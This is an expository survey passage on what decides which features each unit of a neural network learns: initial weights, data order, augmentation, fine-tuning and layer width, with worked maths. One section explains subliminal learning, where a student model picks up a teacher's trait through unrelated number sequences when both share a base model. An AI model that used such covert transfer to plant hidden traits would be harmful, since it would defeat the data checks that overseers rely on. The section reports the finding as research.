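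Later work found the same pattern under broader conditions. Inoue, Park and Okada (2002), in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, attribute the plateau to the permutation symmetry of the hidden units and show that it lasts longer when the teacher's features are more alike. In the limit of a low learning rate, the plateau disappears under natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step for how strongly it changes the network's output. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) finds that networks with anywhere from a few hidden units to a million show a plateau and a switch to specialisation as the amount of training data increases. After the switch, the learning curves for 10 units and for a million coincide.

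The equations for the plateau show that initial overlaps matter, but they don't give a simple rule for predicting which unit learns which feature. *Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation* (2024) proves such a rule for a related problem, in which gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, recovers several hidden directions from a noisy multidimensional array. A greedy procedure predicts which estimate recovers which direction. It builds a table from the initial correlations between estimates and directions, pairs the row and column of the largest entry, deletes both, and repeats.

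Suppose two units had these entries in such a table:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Unit 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The greedy rule pairs unit 1 with feature A and leaves unit 2 with feature B, which unit 2 barely resembled at the start. The opposite assignment has a higher total resemblance, 0.17 instead of 0.11. If ordinary networks behave similarly, one cannot predict what a unit will learn from its initial weights alone, because another unit may be the first to learn the feature closest to those weights.

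*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) does use the highest-total assignment, but as a measure of how well a student's initial weights match the teacher overall. Its score for a pair of units also includes their output weights:

$$s_{ij} = a_i\,a_j^\star\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j^\star).$$

Here $a$ is a unit's output weight, $\mathbf{w}$ is its incoming weights, and a star marks the teacher's weights. A student unit that points in the right direction but has the wrong output sign gets a negative score. If both the direction and the output sign are reversed, the product is positive, but in ReLU networks the paper counts the pair as having no overlap, because $-\mathrm{relu}(-z)$ is not the same function as $\mathrm{relu}(z)$.

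### Two units and one target

The teacher-student equations are hard to solve by hand, but a smaller example has an exact solution. Two units contribute $c_1$ and $c_2$ to a single output, whose target is 1. Each contribution is a product of equal weights. The error is $e = 1 - c_1 - c_2$, the loss is $e^2/2$, and training follows gradient flow.

Start with two factors, such as an incoming and an outgoing weight with no nonlinearity between them. If both weights of unit $i$ equal $w_i$, then $c_i = w_i^2$ and each weight changes at the rate

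$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\,e.$$

Both units receive the same error, so their weights grow by the same percentage at every moment, and the ratio between their contributions stays where the initial weights set it. If the contributions start at 0.02 and 0.01, the units end up with 2/3 and 1/3 of the feature.

With a third factor the result is very different. Now $c_i = u_i^3$, and each factor changes at the rate

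$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = u_i^2\,e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{u_i}\right) = -e.$$

The value of $1/u$ falls at the same rate in both units, so the gap between them stays constant. Suppose the units start at $u_1 = 0.2$ and $u_2 = 0.1$. Their values of $1/u$ are then 5 and 10, a gap of 5. Training ends when $u_1^3 + u_2^3 = 1$. With the gap still at 5, this gives $u_1 \approx 0.998$ and $u_2 \approx 0.167$, so the final contributions, $u_1^3$ and $u_2^3$, are about 0.995 and 0.005.

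The starting contributions here were 0.008 and 0.001. With two factors, the same 8-to-1 lead would have produced final contributions of 0.89 and 0.11. The third factor makes the larger unit grow faster even in percentage terms. The larger unit then removes nearly all the error that would have driven the smaller unit's growth before the smaller unit can become useful.

The size of the initial weights matters as well as their ratio. With three factors, starting values of 0.2 and 0.19 lead to final contributions of 0.65 and 0.35. Starting values ten times smaller, 0.02 and 0.019, lead to 0.98 and 0.02. The values in each pair differ by 5%, but the smaller weights have much further to grow, which gives the leading unit more time to pull ahead.

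Swapping the two units' starting values swaps their final contributions, and if the values are exactly equal, each unit contributes half. The example therefore shows two of the cases that researchers have to distinguish when comparing networks. A feature can move to another unit because that unit started ahead, or it can be split between units because neither had enough of a lead.

### Pairing untrained networks by what they later learn

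An ordinary task comes with no list of features to compare the initial weights with, so Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) used a second network as the reference in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*. They trained two fully connected networks from different random weights, each with its own data order, usually for five epochs. The main experiments used Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 were similar.

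After training, the researchers recorded every hidden unit's activations, usually on 10,000 images. In each layer, they then looked for the one-to-one pairing of units that maximized the total similarity between paired units' activations. This method is called activation matching, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing efficiently. Reordering one network's units to follow the pairing greatly lowered the loss barrier between the two trained networks. The barrier disappeared completely in wide enough networks but partly remained in narrower ones, though the researchers could not rule out that a better permutation existed.

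They then applied the permutation found in the trained networks to one network's initial weights, averaged the result with the other's, and tested the average without any training. It classified images significantly better than chance. In networks with one hidden layer, averaging more than two sets of matched initial weights improved accuracy further. Comparatively little training was enough to find a suitable permutation.

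Benzing and colleagues even found good permutations without any training. If moving from one network's initial weights towards the other's reordered weights lowers the loss, that movement should point against the gradient. They therefore looked for the permutation whose movement was best aligned with a descent direction. The plain gradient did not work well enough, but the search succeeded when they used the update direction of a more powerful optimiser and considered the movement from both networks' positions. The resulting averages performed about as well as those based on trained networks.

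The experiments on convolutional networks gave different results. Reordering still lowered the barrier between trained networks, but in most settings a notable barrier remained, even in wide networks. The average of the reordered initial weights did not perform notably better than chance, and the search that needs no training also failed. High learning rates, close to the point where training becomes unstable, raised the barrier between trained networks. This effect appeared with several convolutional designs and datasets, and with both AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and gradient descent with momentum. The researchers looked for it in fully connected networks and did not find it.

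The result for fully connected networks is good evidence that what a unit learns is related to its initial weights. Averaging two random sets of weights gives another random set, even after a reordering that is unrelated to the weights. If the average performs above chance, the permutation must contain information about the initial weights, although it was computed from the trained networks. A plausible explanation is that a wide layer has so many units that most of them have a counterpart in the other network whose random weights happen to lean in a similar useful direction. Averaging keeps what the two have in common and partly cancels the rest.

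The result does not show that every feature's position is settled before training begins. Accuracy is measured over the whole network, so a weak correlation across thousands of units could raise it above chance even if many of those units later changed roles. The permutation found without training performs similarly to the one found after training, but the two may pair different units. Sharma and colleagues later found that one permutation from the end of training aligns two whole training runs, which suggests that pairings are fairly stable, but this result also concerns whole networks, not individual units. A more direct test is to retrain from the same initial weights on different batches and see which features stay in place.

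A unit's initial weights could determine what it learns even if averaging two such networks produced nothing useful, so the convolutional result also isn't evidence that positions are undecided at the start. High learning rates weaken the idea that all solutions are reorderings of one another, but a remaining barrier could mean that the networks divide features differently or have different features, or that the search missed a better permutation.

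### When the initial weights also select the features

So far, every run has learned the same features, and only their positions have varied. When networks learn addition modulo a number $p$, the features can vary too. The task is to compute the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$, as when adding hours on a clock. Networks often solve it by placing the numbers on circles. A circle of frequency $k$ puts the number $t$ at the angle $2\pi kt/p$, so adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles. For odd $p$ there are $(p-1)/2$ different frequencies, and a network needs only some of them.

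Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, listed the frequencies that networks learned for $p=113$, where 56 are available. Four small transformers that differed in their seeds learned these sets:

| Seed | Frequencies learned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 |
| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

Only frequency 56 appears twice. If each network had drawn its frequencies at random from the 56 possible frequencies, we would expect about 1.3 matches across all pairs of networks, so the sets look much like random draws. Networks with a single hidden layer and no attention learned between 10 and 15 frequencies each, and again no frequency appeared in all four seeds.

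When $p$ is prime, the network is equally likely to learn any frequency across seeds, provided that the initial weights for every number come from the same distribution and the training data are not biased toward particular numbers. This is because multiplying every number by a fixed $m$ preserves addition, since $ma + mb = m(a+b)$, but turns each frequency into another. The argument resembles the one for reordering units, except that here the symmetry is in the task.

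In other tasks, networks learn some features more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks to combine reorderings of five objects. In this task, the counterparts of frequencies are called representations, and they differ in size and usefulness. Over 50 seeds, networks learned two of them most often: a one-dimensional representation of whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one called the standard representation. They never learned the six-dimensional one. Usefulness alone did not explain the pattern, because networks learned the standard representation more often than a variant of the same size that performs better for a given total weight. The random initial weights therefore determine which features a network learns, but the task and training method make some features much more likely than others.

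#### Which frequencies survive

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked whether the initial weights can predict which frequencies survive training. Their networks turn each of two input numbers into an initially random vector, called an embedding, and pass both embeddings through two hidden layers of 100 units. A frequency's signal is the total squared size of its component in the embeddings. Every frequency has some signal at the start, but only three to five still have a significant signal by the end of training.

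To isolate the effect of the embeddings, the researchers trained 50 networks from each of ten initial embeddings, varying the other initial weights and the dataset. A frequency's initial signal had a correlation of 0.85 with how often that frequency survived, but some frequencies with large initial signals disappeared.

The correlation could have reflected some other property of the embeddings, so the researchers also changed the signal directly. A frequency survived in nearly every run when they raised its signal well above the rest, and rarely survived when they lowered it well below the rest. They also tried giving two frequencies substantial signals and setting all the others to almost zero. The larger of the two always survived, but training sometimes brought back one of the near-zero frequencies instead of the second largest. These interventions are the strongest evidence here that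 the initial weights influence which features a network learns.

Frequencies whose signals shrank least in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier that combined signal and early change separated surviving from lost frequencies with 83.8% accuracy. However, with $p=59$ there are 29 frequencies, and if three to five of them survive, predicting that none will is right 83–90% of the time. The classifier therefore added little, unless its sample had a more even mix of surviving and lost frequencies.

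Frequencies also affect one another's chances of surviving training. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency from a network, the network could no longer do the task. The loss was still considerable with two frequencies and close to zero with three. Larger embeddings left more frequencies at the end of training, while a stronger penalty on the weights left fewer. A frequency's survival therefore depends on how it compares with the others at the start and on how many the network can keep, so its initial signal alone gives only a probability that it will survive.

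#### One frequency in each unit

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same process inside individual units. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on addition modulo 23. Each unit's initial weights contain a mixture of all 11 frequencies, but after training each unit has only one. Together the units cover all 11 frequencies, with an average of about 47 units for each, so the initial weights decide only which units learn which frequency.

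For their theory, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring and assumed very small initial weights. The units then barely affect one another early in training, and neither do the frequencies within a unit. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the sizes of one frequency in a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. These weights form waves over the numbers from 0 to $p-1$, and each wave has a phase, which describes where it starts. The misalignment $D$ is twice the incoming phase minus the outgoing phase. The sizes grow approximately as

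$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D.$$

When the phases are aligned, $\cos D = 1$ and these are the growth equations for the three-factor product $\alpha^2\beta$. As in the two-unit example, growth speeds up with size, so a modest early lead becomes overwhelming. Here the lead is one frequency's over the others in the same unit, rather than one unit's over another in learning a feature.

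Misaligned phases slow this growth, or even reverse it at first, but a third equation describes how they gradually align. A frequency with a large initial size can therefore be overtaken by a smaller one that starts better aligned. When all of a unit's frequencies start at the same size, He and colleagues prove that the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. In experiments with random initial weights, the dominant frequency likewise typically started with a comparatively large size and a small misalignment.

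These results are consistent with the finding that some networks keep only a few frequencies. The network in He and colleagues' study had far more units per available frequency, and it covered every frequency only when the layer was wide enough. Ding and colleagues' networks had 29 available frequencies, narrower hidden layers and a strong weight penalty. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause of the difference in coverage. But when networks have enough units for every frequency, those trained from different seeds learn the same features in different units. With fewer units, changing the seed can also leave one network without a frequency that another relies on.

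## What data order and augmentation change when the starting weights are the same

Two networks that start from the same weights begin with every unit in the same position. If they see the training images in a different order, with different random crops and flips, their gradients differ from the first batch. Researchers call this variation SGD noise, after stochastic gradient descent. In most image networks, the initial weights alone don't decide where each feature goes, because SGD noise has a large effect at first, which fades as training goes on.

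### Copying a partly trained network

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how long the noise matters. They trained a network for $k$ steps and made two copies of it. Each copy finished training with its own data order and augmentation draws, ending at weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. The researchers then tested 30 evenly spaced blends along the straight line between the two. If $E(W)$ is the share of images that a network with weights $W$ gets wrong, the barrier is

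$$\max_{\alpha}\,E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2\big) - \tfrac12\big[E(W_1)+E(W_2)\big].$$

This is the loss barrier computed with error instead of loss. The researchers treated the copies as linearly connected if this barrier was below two percentage points.

When they copied the networks before any training, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing in every network but one. The exception was LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, where error rose by less than a percentage point. The larger networks became stable, meaning that the noise no longer created a barrier, at these points:

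| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point the researchers examined.

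A copy made later also has fewer steps left in which to diverge, which could produce the same pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after copying ResNet-20 and VGG-16 and gave every copy a full-length run. The barriers were indistinguishable from those measured without the restart, so the pattern depends on the network's state when it is copied.

A low barrier is good evidence that most features have kept their positions. Averaging two networks combines unit 12 of one with unit 12 of the other, and in the two-unit example this destroyed the function because the units did different jobs. Copies made after the stable point still work when averaged without reordering, so units with the same index must still do compatible jobs. A high barrier is harder to interpret because it can occur when features have moved, are divided differently, or are missing.

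### One source of randomness is enough

Frankle and colleagues varied data order and augmentation together, while Summers and Dinneen varied each source of randomness separately. For each source, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 ResNet-14 networks on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs and counted how often two networks from the same group predicted different classes for the same test image.

| What differed between runs | Disagreement |
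|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% |
| Data order | 10.6% |
| Augmentation draws | 10.7% |
| Hardware rounding | 10.5% |
| All four | 10.7% |
| One initial weight, by the smallest possible amount | 10.6% |

The effects are not additive, because training amplifies any difference, however small. Hardware rounding changes predictions about as much as a new seed does. Summers and Dinneen changed the last binary digit of a single first-layer weight and compared the result with an unchanged run. The two runs differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. The same kind of change had almost no effect on a model without hidden layers, for which training always converges to the same minimum, but adding one hidden layer made the model sensitive. A small language model behaved like the image networks, with 17.3% disagreement for new initial weights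 and 17.7% for a one-digit change.

In short training runs, varying the data order and augmentation along with the initial weights adds some variation in accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports that after 4 epochs, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.38% when only the initial weights varied and 0.45% when the order and augmentation seeds varied too. After 64 epochs, the figures were 0.158% and 0.160%. In 128-epoch runs, a network with one initial weight multiplied by 1.001 disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

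Predictions are only indirect evidence of feature positions. Reordering a network's units leaves its predictions unchanged, and two networks could predict differently on many difficult images while keeping most features in the same units. Changing the initial weights makes two networks' predictions differ as much as changing the data order does, but only changing the initial weights removes any reason to expect unit 12 of one network to resemble unit 12 of the other.

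This distinction may also explain an apparent conflict over timing. Summers and Dinneen found that accuracy varied almost as much between runs when the noise began after 50 of the 500 epochs as when it was present from the start. That is 10% of the way through training, well after ResNet-20 became stable in the copying experiment. The networks and training schedules differ, but both results can be true because linearly connected networks can still classify individual images differently.

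### Changing a single weight

Kwok and colleagues removed the noise from training to see how small a difference could separate two runs. They trained two copies of a network on the same images in the same order, with the same augmentations and deterministic arithmetic, so the copies finished with identical weights if left alone. During training, they disturbed the weights of one copy once, at a chosen step. Some disturbances were random Gaussian noise. Others followed the gradient of an extra batch, as if that copy had taken one additional training step. They measured the size of each disturbance relative to the network's initial weights.

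In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, disturbing the weights by 0.01% at the start of training led to a large barrier between the runs at the end. The researchers then applied noise of this size to fewer and fewer weights. Changing a single weight still separated the runs, even though the change was well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware.

This sensitivity fades quickly. The same disturbances produced much lower barriers when they came 0.5% of the way through training, which in the standard setup is about 125 of 25,000 steps, or a third of one pass through the images. The learning rate was still gradually rising in its warm-up period. Halfway through training, only a disturbance of about 10% created any barrier.

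In the experiment by Frankle and colleagues, ResNet-20 became stable after about 3% of training, but their noise continued at every step after the network was copied. When Kwok and colleagues repeated that experiment, continuing noise produced barriers at least as high as a single disturbance did. The direction of the disturbance also mattered, but mainly later in training. At the start, both random noise and an extra gradient step led to high barriers.

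How the runs separate is not fully understood. In Saad and Solla's equations, small differences between units grow exponentially during the plateau, but in ResNet-20, neither the distance between the two copies' weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training.

#### Reordering does not undo the separation

Kwok and colleagues tested whether the barrier arises because the disturbance made some units exchange roles. In that case, both copies would have the same features in a different order, and reordering one copy would remove the barrier. They reordered the units using weight matching, which pairs units whose incoming and outgoing weights are similar, but this did not lower the barriers. The runs therefore seem to differ in more than the order of their units.

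The matching algorithm does not always find the best permutation, and Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that a better search that uses more compute might reduce the barriers. They think this is unlikely, because weight matching does reduce barriers to some degree between networks with different initial weights. Every unit in those pairs starts in an unrelated position, so the matching has a lot of reordering to undo. In copies that start from the same weights, many features may never have moved, so the matching would have little to correct.

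Kwok and colleagues also recorded the share of units that the matching left in place. Across the ResNet-20 runs, this share tended to be smaller when the barrier was higher and when the copies' weights were further apart, but the correlation was weak. The paper shows the shares only in a scatter plot and gives no average. In the transformers they tested, the matching left every unit in place, even though there were barriers between some of the copies.

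Even if a high share of units matched their counterparts in the other copy, that would not prove that the features had stayed in the same positions. Both copies begin with the same weights, and a unit that keeps some trace of them may match its counterpart even if it now responds to something else. Comparing the units' activations on the same images would be a more direct test.

Other measurements also suggest real differences in function. The copies' last hidden representations were less alike when the barrier was higher. In ResNet-20, combining two copies' predictions helped more when their representations differed more, as one would expect if each had learned something the other had not. Vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 did not show this second pattern.

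#### Training settings

Kwok and colleagues repeated the ResNet-20 experiment with different settings. Making the warm-up ten times longer reduced the barriers, while replacing gradient descent with Adam raised them. A wider and shallower network with a similar number of weights was the most stable, and combining it with the longer warm-up improved stability further. Even this combination did not eliminate the barriers after a disturbance at the start.

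The paper's results for batch size and weight decay (the penalty on squared weights) are unclear because its main text and appendix contradict each other. According to the main text, batches four times larger made training more stable and weight decay made it less stable, but the appendix reports the opposite for both.

Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, gave pairs of networks the same initial weights but different data orders and augmentation draws. They found that these differences had little effect in smaller networks. Pairs with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on handwritten digits, stayed linearly connected under gradient descent. With Adam at a high learning rate, the barrier between them on test images was 2.86 percentage points, and a warm-up reduced it to 0.23.

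Adam's effect was much larger in deeper networks, even those without nonlinear functions. An eight-layer linear network had a barrier of 0.06 points when trained with gradient descent at a moderate learning rate, and 74 points when trained with Adam. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the difference to the way Adam adapts each weight's step size.

Barriers were also larger on more complex image sets and when a layer applied the same weights at every location in the image. A layer whose units took input from small patches but had separate weights for each location remained well connected. Convolution uses both small patches and shared weights, so the sharing seems to be responsible for the larger barriers.

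These experiments fit the idea that it is easiest to change which feature a unit will learn before the unit starts to specialize. A longer warm-up keeps the first steps small, so the initial differences between units may have more influence than the first few batches. Neither study tracked individual units, so this explanation remains untested.

### Two roles of augmentation

An augmentation policy is the set of allowed changes to the images, such as mirror flips, crops and colour shifts. Random draws determine which change each image gets on each pass. New draws act like a new data order because both slightly alter the gradients. Summers and Dinneen found that networks disagreed by nearly the same amount whether the draws or the data order changed.

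A new augmentation policy changes the task. If the road-sign networks train on images with strong random colour changes, a red rim is no longer reliably red, so shape becomes more useful and a red detector less useful. Every network trained under this policy might lack the red-rim feature, whatever its seed. Randomly mirroring images without changing their labels could make a network treat left-turn and right-turn arrows alike.

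#### Mirrored pairs

The most direct tests of an augmentation policy involve mirror flips. Suppose one run starts from weights $\theta$ and trains on images $x_1, x_2, \dots$, while a second starts with every filter mirrored and trains on the mirrored images $\tau(x_1), \tau(x_2), \dots$. Each training step in the second run mirrors the corresponding step in the first, so the second run ends with a mirrored copy of the first network. In practice this is only approximate for some networks, because layers that skip pixels often start from the left edge of the image. If mirrored images are as common as the originals and the initial weights have no preferred side, both runs are equally likely. Across seeds, a given unit is then as likely to detect a left-facing shape as a right-facing one.

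Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, took the argument further. If most trained networks are reorderings of one another, then a network's mirrored copy should be close to a reordering of the network itself. Let $\psi_j$ hold the filters of layer $j$. There should then be permutations such that

$$\tau(\psi_j) \approx P_j\,\psi_j\,P_{j-1}^\top.$$

The one-row filter $(1,0,-1)$ responds when the left side of a patch is brighter than the right, and its mirror image $(-1,0,1)$ responds in the opposite case. If a first layer has both filters, mirroring them has the same effect as swapping the two units. The filter $(1,-2,1)$ is its own mirror image, so it doesn't need a matching filter. In general, each unit should either be symmetric or have its mirror image in the same layer.

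To test this, Bökman and Kahl mirrored every filter in a trained network, reordered the units by activation matching and averaged the result with the original network. Their barrier is the relative loss of accuracy at the midpoint. They also measured how much the network's output changed when they mirrored the input. The results for VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10, averaged over 18 to 24 networks of each type, were:

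| Training | Change in output | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.410 | 0.050 |
| Random flips | 0.282 | 0.040 |
| Random flips and a penalty on changes in output | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| Mirrored pairs built into the network | almost 0 | 0.001 |

Random flips alone lowered the barrier only slightly. Networks trained without flips already came fairly close to having mirrored pairs, probably because ordinary photographs show objects facing both ways. The penalty had a much stronger effect. In one network trained with it, every first-layer filter was either symmetric or had a close mirrored twin. The pairs in a network trained with flips alone were less exact.

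The same penalty reduced the barrier from 0.038 to 0.005 in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Self-supervised versions of the network had barriers of 0.08 to 0.17. They train on unlabelled images with aggressive augmentation, including flips, and learn to give similar outputs for differently altered versions of an image. Yet their units do not seem to form neat mirrored pairs. Poor matching could also explain some of the higher barriers.

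#### Other policies

There is less evidence for other augmentation policies. *SEIS* (2026) compares ResNet-18 classifiers trained with and without affine augmentation, which includes rotating, scaling and shifting images. Its equivariance score is high when a change to the image produces a predictable change in a layer's activations. In deep layers the score was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without, so augmentation helped the network retain geometric information. However, the score describes subspaces of a layer's activations and does not identify which units carry the information.

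For colour, *Planckian Jitter* (2022) uses a measure that applies to single units. It compares a unit's activation on colour images with its activation on greyscale versions of them:

$$\text{colour selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{total activation on greyscale images}}{\text{total activation on colour images}}.$$

A unit that scores above 0.25 counts as highly colour-selective, and one below 0.1 as practically colour-blind. The measure can show whether an augmentation policy leaves fewer colour detectors in a layer, but not whether the remaining detectors have moved.

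These tests show that a policy can change which features a network learns, or how it arranges them within a layer. None of them follows the same unit from one set of initial weights through training under two policies, so a policy's effect on the position of a given feature is still largely unmeasured.

### Positions after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training a finished network on a new task, so networks fine-tuned from the same model start from the same weights, very late in training. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random initial weights. When they took a ResNet-50 checkpoint from late in training on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it to classify CIFAR-10, disturbances of up to 1% produced no measurable barrier.

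Longer pre-training does not always make fine-tuning more stable. On two language tasks, the barriers between fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT were highest for the model with the most pre-training. OLMo-1B, a more recent language model, was also less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems after further pre-training.

In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) examined whether units keep their positions in larger language models. Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. Wang compared eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families with their post-trained versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of weights are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated. Post-training changed nearly every weight matrix, but the average cosine within each transformer block was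 at least 0.99.

Cosine similarity compares each weight with the one in the same place, so reordering should lower it sharply. Wang confirmed this by shuffling the attention heads in one block of each of three models without changing the block's output. The cosine for the attention weights fell from 0.999–1.000 to 0.07–0.15. Shuffling the MLP units in a block of Qwen2.5-1.5B lowered the MLP cosine from about 1.000 to 0.002. The high cosines before shuffling therefore show that post-training had left the heads and units in their original order. Each unit probably still did much the same job, though comparing weights does not test what the units respond to.

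Continued pre-training, which trains a model on a large amount of new text, changes the weights much more. The weights of Qwen2.5 versions specialised in code or mathematics had average cosine similarities of only 0.52–0.75 with those of the original model. A complete reshuffle would bring the cosine similarity for the large matrices close to zero, so much of the original arrangement probably survives. But the averages include normalisation weights, which may look similar even after a reshuffle.

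Wang also blended the transformer blocks of each post-trained or specialised model with those of its base model. This created no barrier in four post-trained models, but loss rose by 6.7–7.8 nats in the 1.5-billion-parameter code and mathematics models. A one-nat rise divides the probability that the model gives the correct token by about 2.7 on average. Loss also rose by about 2.7 nats in the post-trained Llama-3.2-1B, although its blocks had cosines of 0.990–0.995 with those of the base model, so a high cosine does not guarantee a smooth path.

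### Why subliminal learning needs a shared start

A shared starting model also allows a trait to pass from one model to another through apparently unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate number sequences. A student model fine-tuned on those sequences also came to prefer owls. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

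A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let acquiring the trait change the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For a given input, the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs change with each weight near $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

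$$\delta = \eta\,J^\top J\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from $\Delta$, the change that gave the teacher its trait, on any input. If $\Delta$ affects the model's output on an input, even a list of numbers, the step points partly towards $\Delta$. When $\Delta$ comes from a gradient step on some objective, a small enough step by the student also improves the student on that objective. If the student learns from text sampled from the teacher, its step still does not point away from $\Delta$ on average. The calculation covers only small changes, so it does not guarantee that the trait survives a long fine-tuning run.

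The argument fails if the student starts from other weights, $\theta_0'$. The student's outputs already differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait, and its matrix $J'$ relates different weights to those outputs, so its step can point towards or away from $\Delta$. Even adding $\Delta$ directly to the student's weights would probably not produce the trait, because the affected units may hold different features.

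But the two models don't need to number their units the same way. If the student starts from a reordered copy of the shared weights, $T\theta_0$, its step is $T\delta$ instead of $\delta$, because reordering commutes with gradient descent. The student then learns the same behaviour with its units in a different order. Models trained from different seeds are usually not exact reorderings of each other.

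## How architecture and optimiser move features between units, layers and branches

Networks that differ only in their seeds or training data have layers of the same width, so every unit in one could have a counterpart in the other. When the architectures differ, some units or layers have no counterpart, even if both networks learn the same features. Changing the optimiser doesn't change the number of units, but it can align features with axes that have no special role in the architecture.

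### Layers of different widths

If one network has 512 units in a layer and another has 256, a one-to-one pairing leaves at least half of the wider layer unmatched. An exact map can still exist from narrow to wide, because copying the narrow layer's 256 units and adding 256 more with outgoing weights of zero gives a wide network with the same output. Going from wide to narrow means discarding or merging units.

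The residual stream has the same asymmetry. Let $O$ be a $512 \times 256$ matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. Then $O^\top O = I$, so $O$ maps a 256-dimensional stream into a 512-dimensional one without changing any length or angle. But $OO^\top$ is not the identity, because it removes half of the wider stream's dimensions. Theus and colleagues used such matrices to align vision transformers with streams of 256 and 512 dimensions. On the line between the two models, the loss rose noticeably near the smaller one, and only blends weighted towards the larger one avoided this. Those blends consist mostly of the larger model, so they are weak evidence that the two models have the same features.

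Comparing the overall statistics of two layers avoids having to pair their units. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image and language models of many widths. They adjusted the training setup to each width so that even very wide networks would learn features, which they do not do under some other common setups. Theory predicts that the units in a wide enough layer of such a network behave like independent draws from one distribution that does not depend on the initial weights.

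The measurements fit this prediction well. Vyas and colleagues trained a residual network on five million small images and recorded the sums that units in its last block compute before the nonlinearity. The sums were normally distributed at the start and clearly not after training, but their distribution after training was nearly the same at every large width. Losses and individual predictions also agreed across large widths. The width needed for agreement grew with task difficulty, from about 128 channels for the small images to 512 for ImageNet and 4,000 dimensions for a language model trained on Wikipedia text.

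If units are independent draws, width determines how many units of each kind a layer contains, and whether it contains a rare kind at all. Suppose one draw in 500 produces a detector for some unusual texture. A layer of 128 units then has no such detector with probability $0.998^{128}$, or about 77%. That probability falls to 36% for 512 units and 0.03% for 4,000.

Gaps of this sort would differ from seed to seed, so a large group of narrow networks would share few of them. Vyas and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of many narrow networks still gave worse results than a single wide network, especially on harder tasks. Narrow networks therefore seem to share a limitation that different random draws cannot fix, although the experiment measured performance and did not identify missing features.

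#### Sharing units or dropping features

When a layer has fewer units than there are useful features, training can leave some features out or give several of them overlapping directions. A small example shows when overlap is better. Three features $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are each 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and each is present independently with probability $p$. The layer has two linear units, and the next layer has to recover all three features.

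One solution gives $f_1$ and $f_2$ a unit each and drops $f_3$. The best constant guess for $f_3$ has an average squared error of $p(1-p)$. Another solution places the three features at 120 degrees to one another:

$$u_1 = f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3, \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}(f_2 - f_3).$$

The next layer reads each feature along its own direction and applies a ReLU. If only one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the others are $-\tfrac12$, which the ReLU turns into 0, so there is no error. If two are present, each reads $\tfrac12$ instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel and every reading is 0. The average total squared error is

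$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12 + 3p^3 = \tfrac32\,p^2(1+p).$$

This is smaller than $p(1-p)$ whenever $p$ is below one third. At $p = 0.05$ the error is 0.004 with overlap and 0.048 without, so sharing gives a lower error when features are rare.

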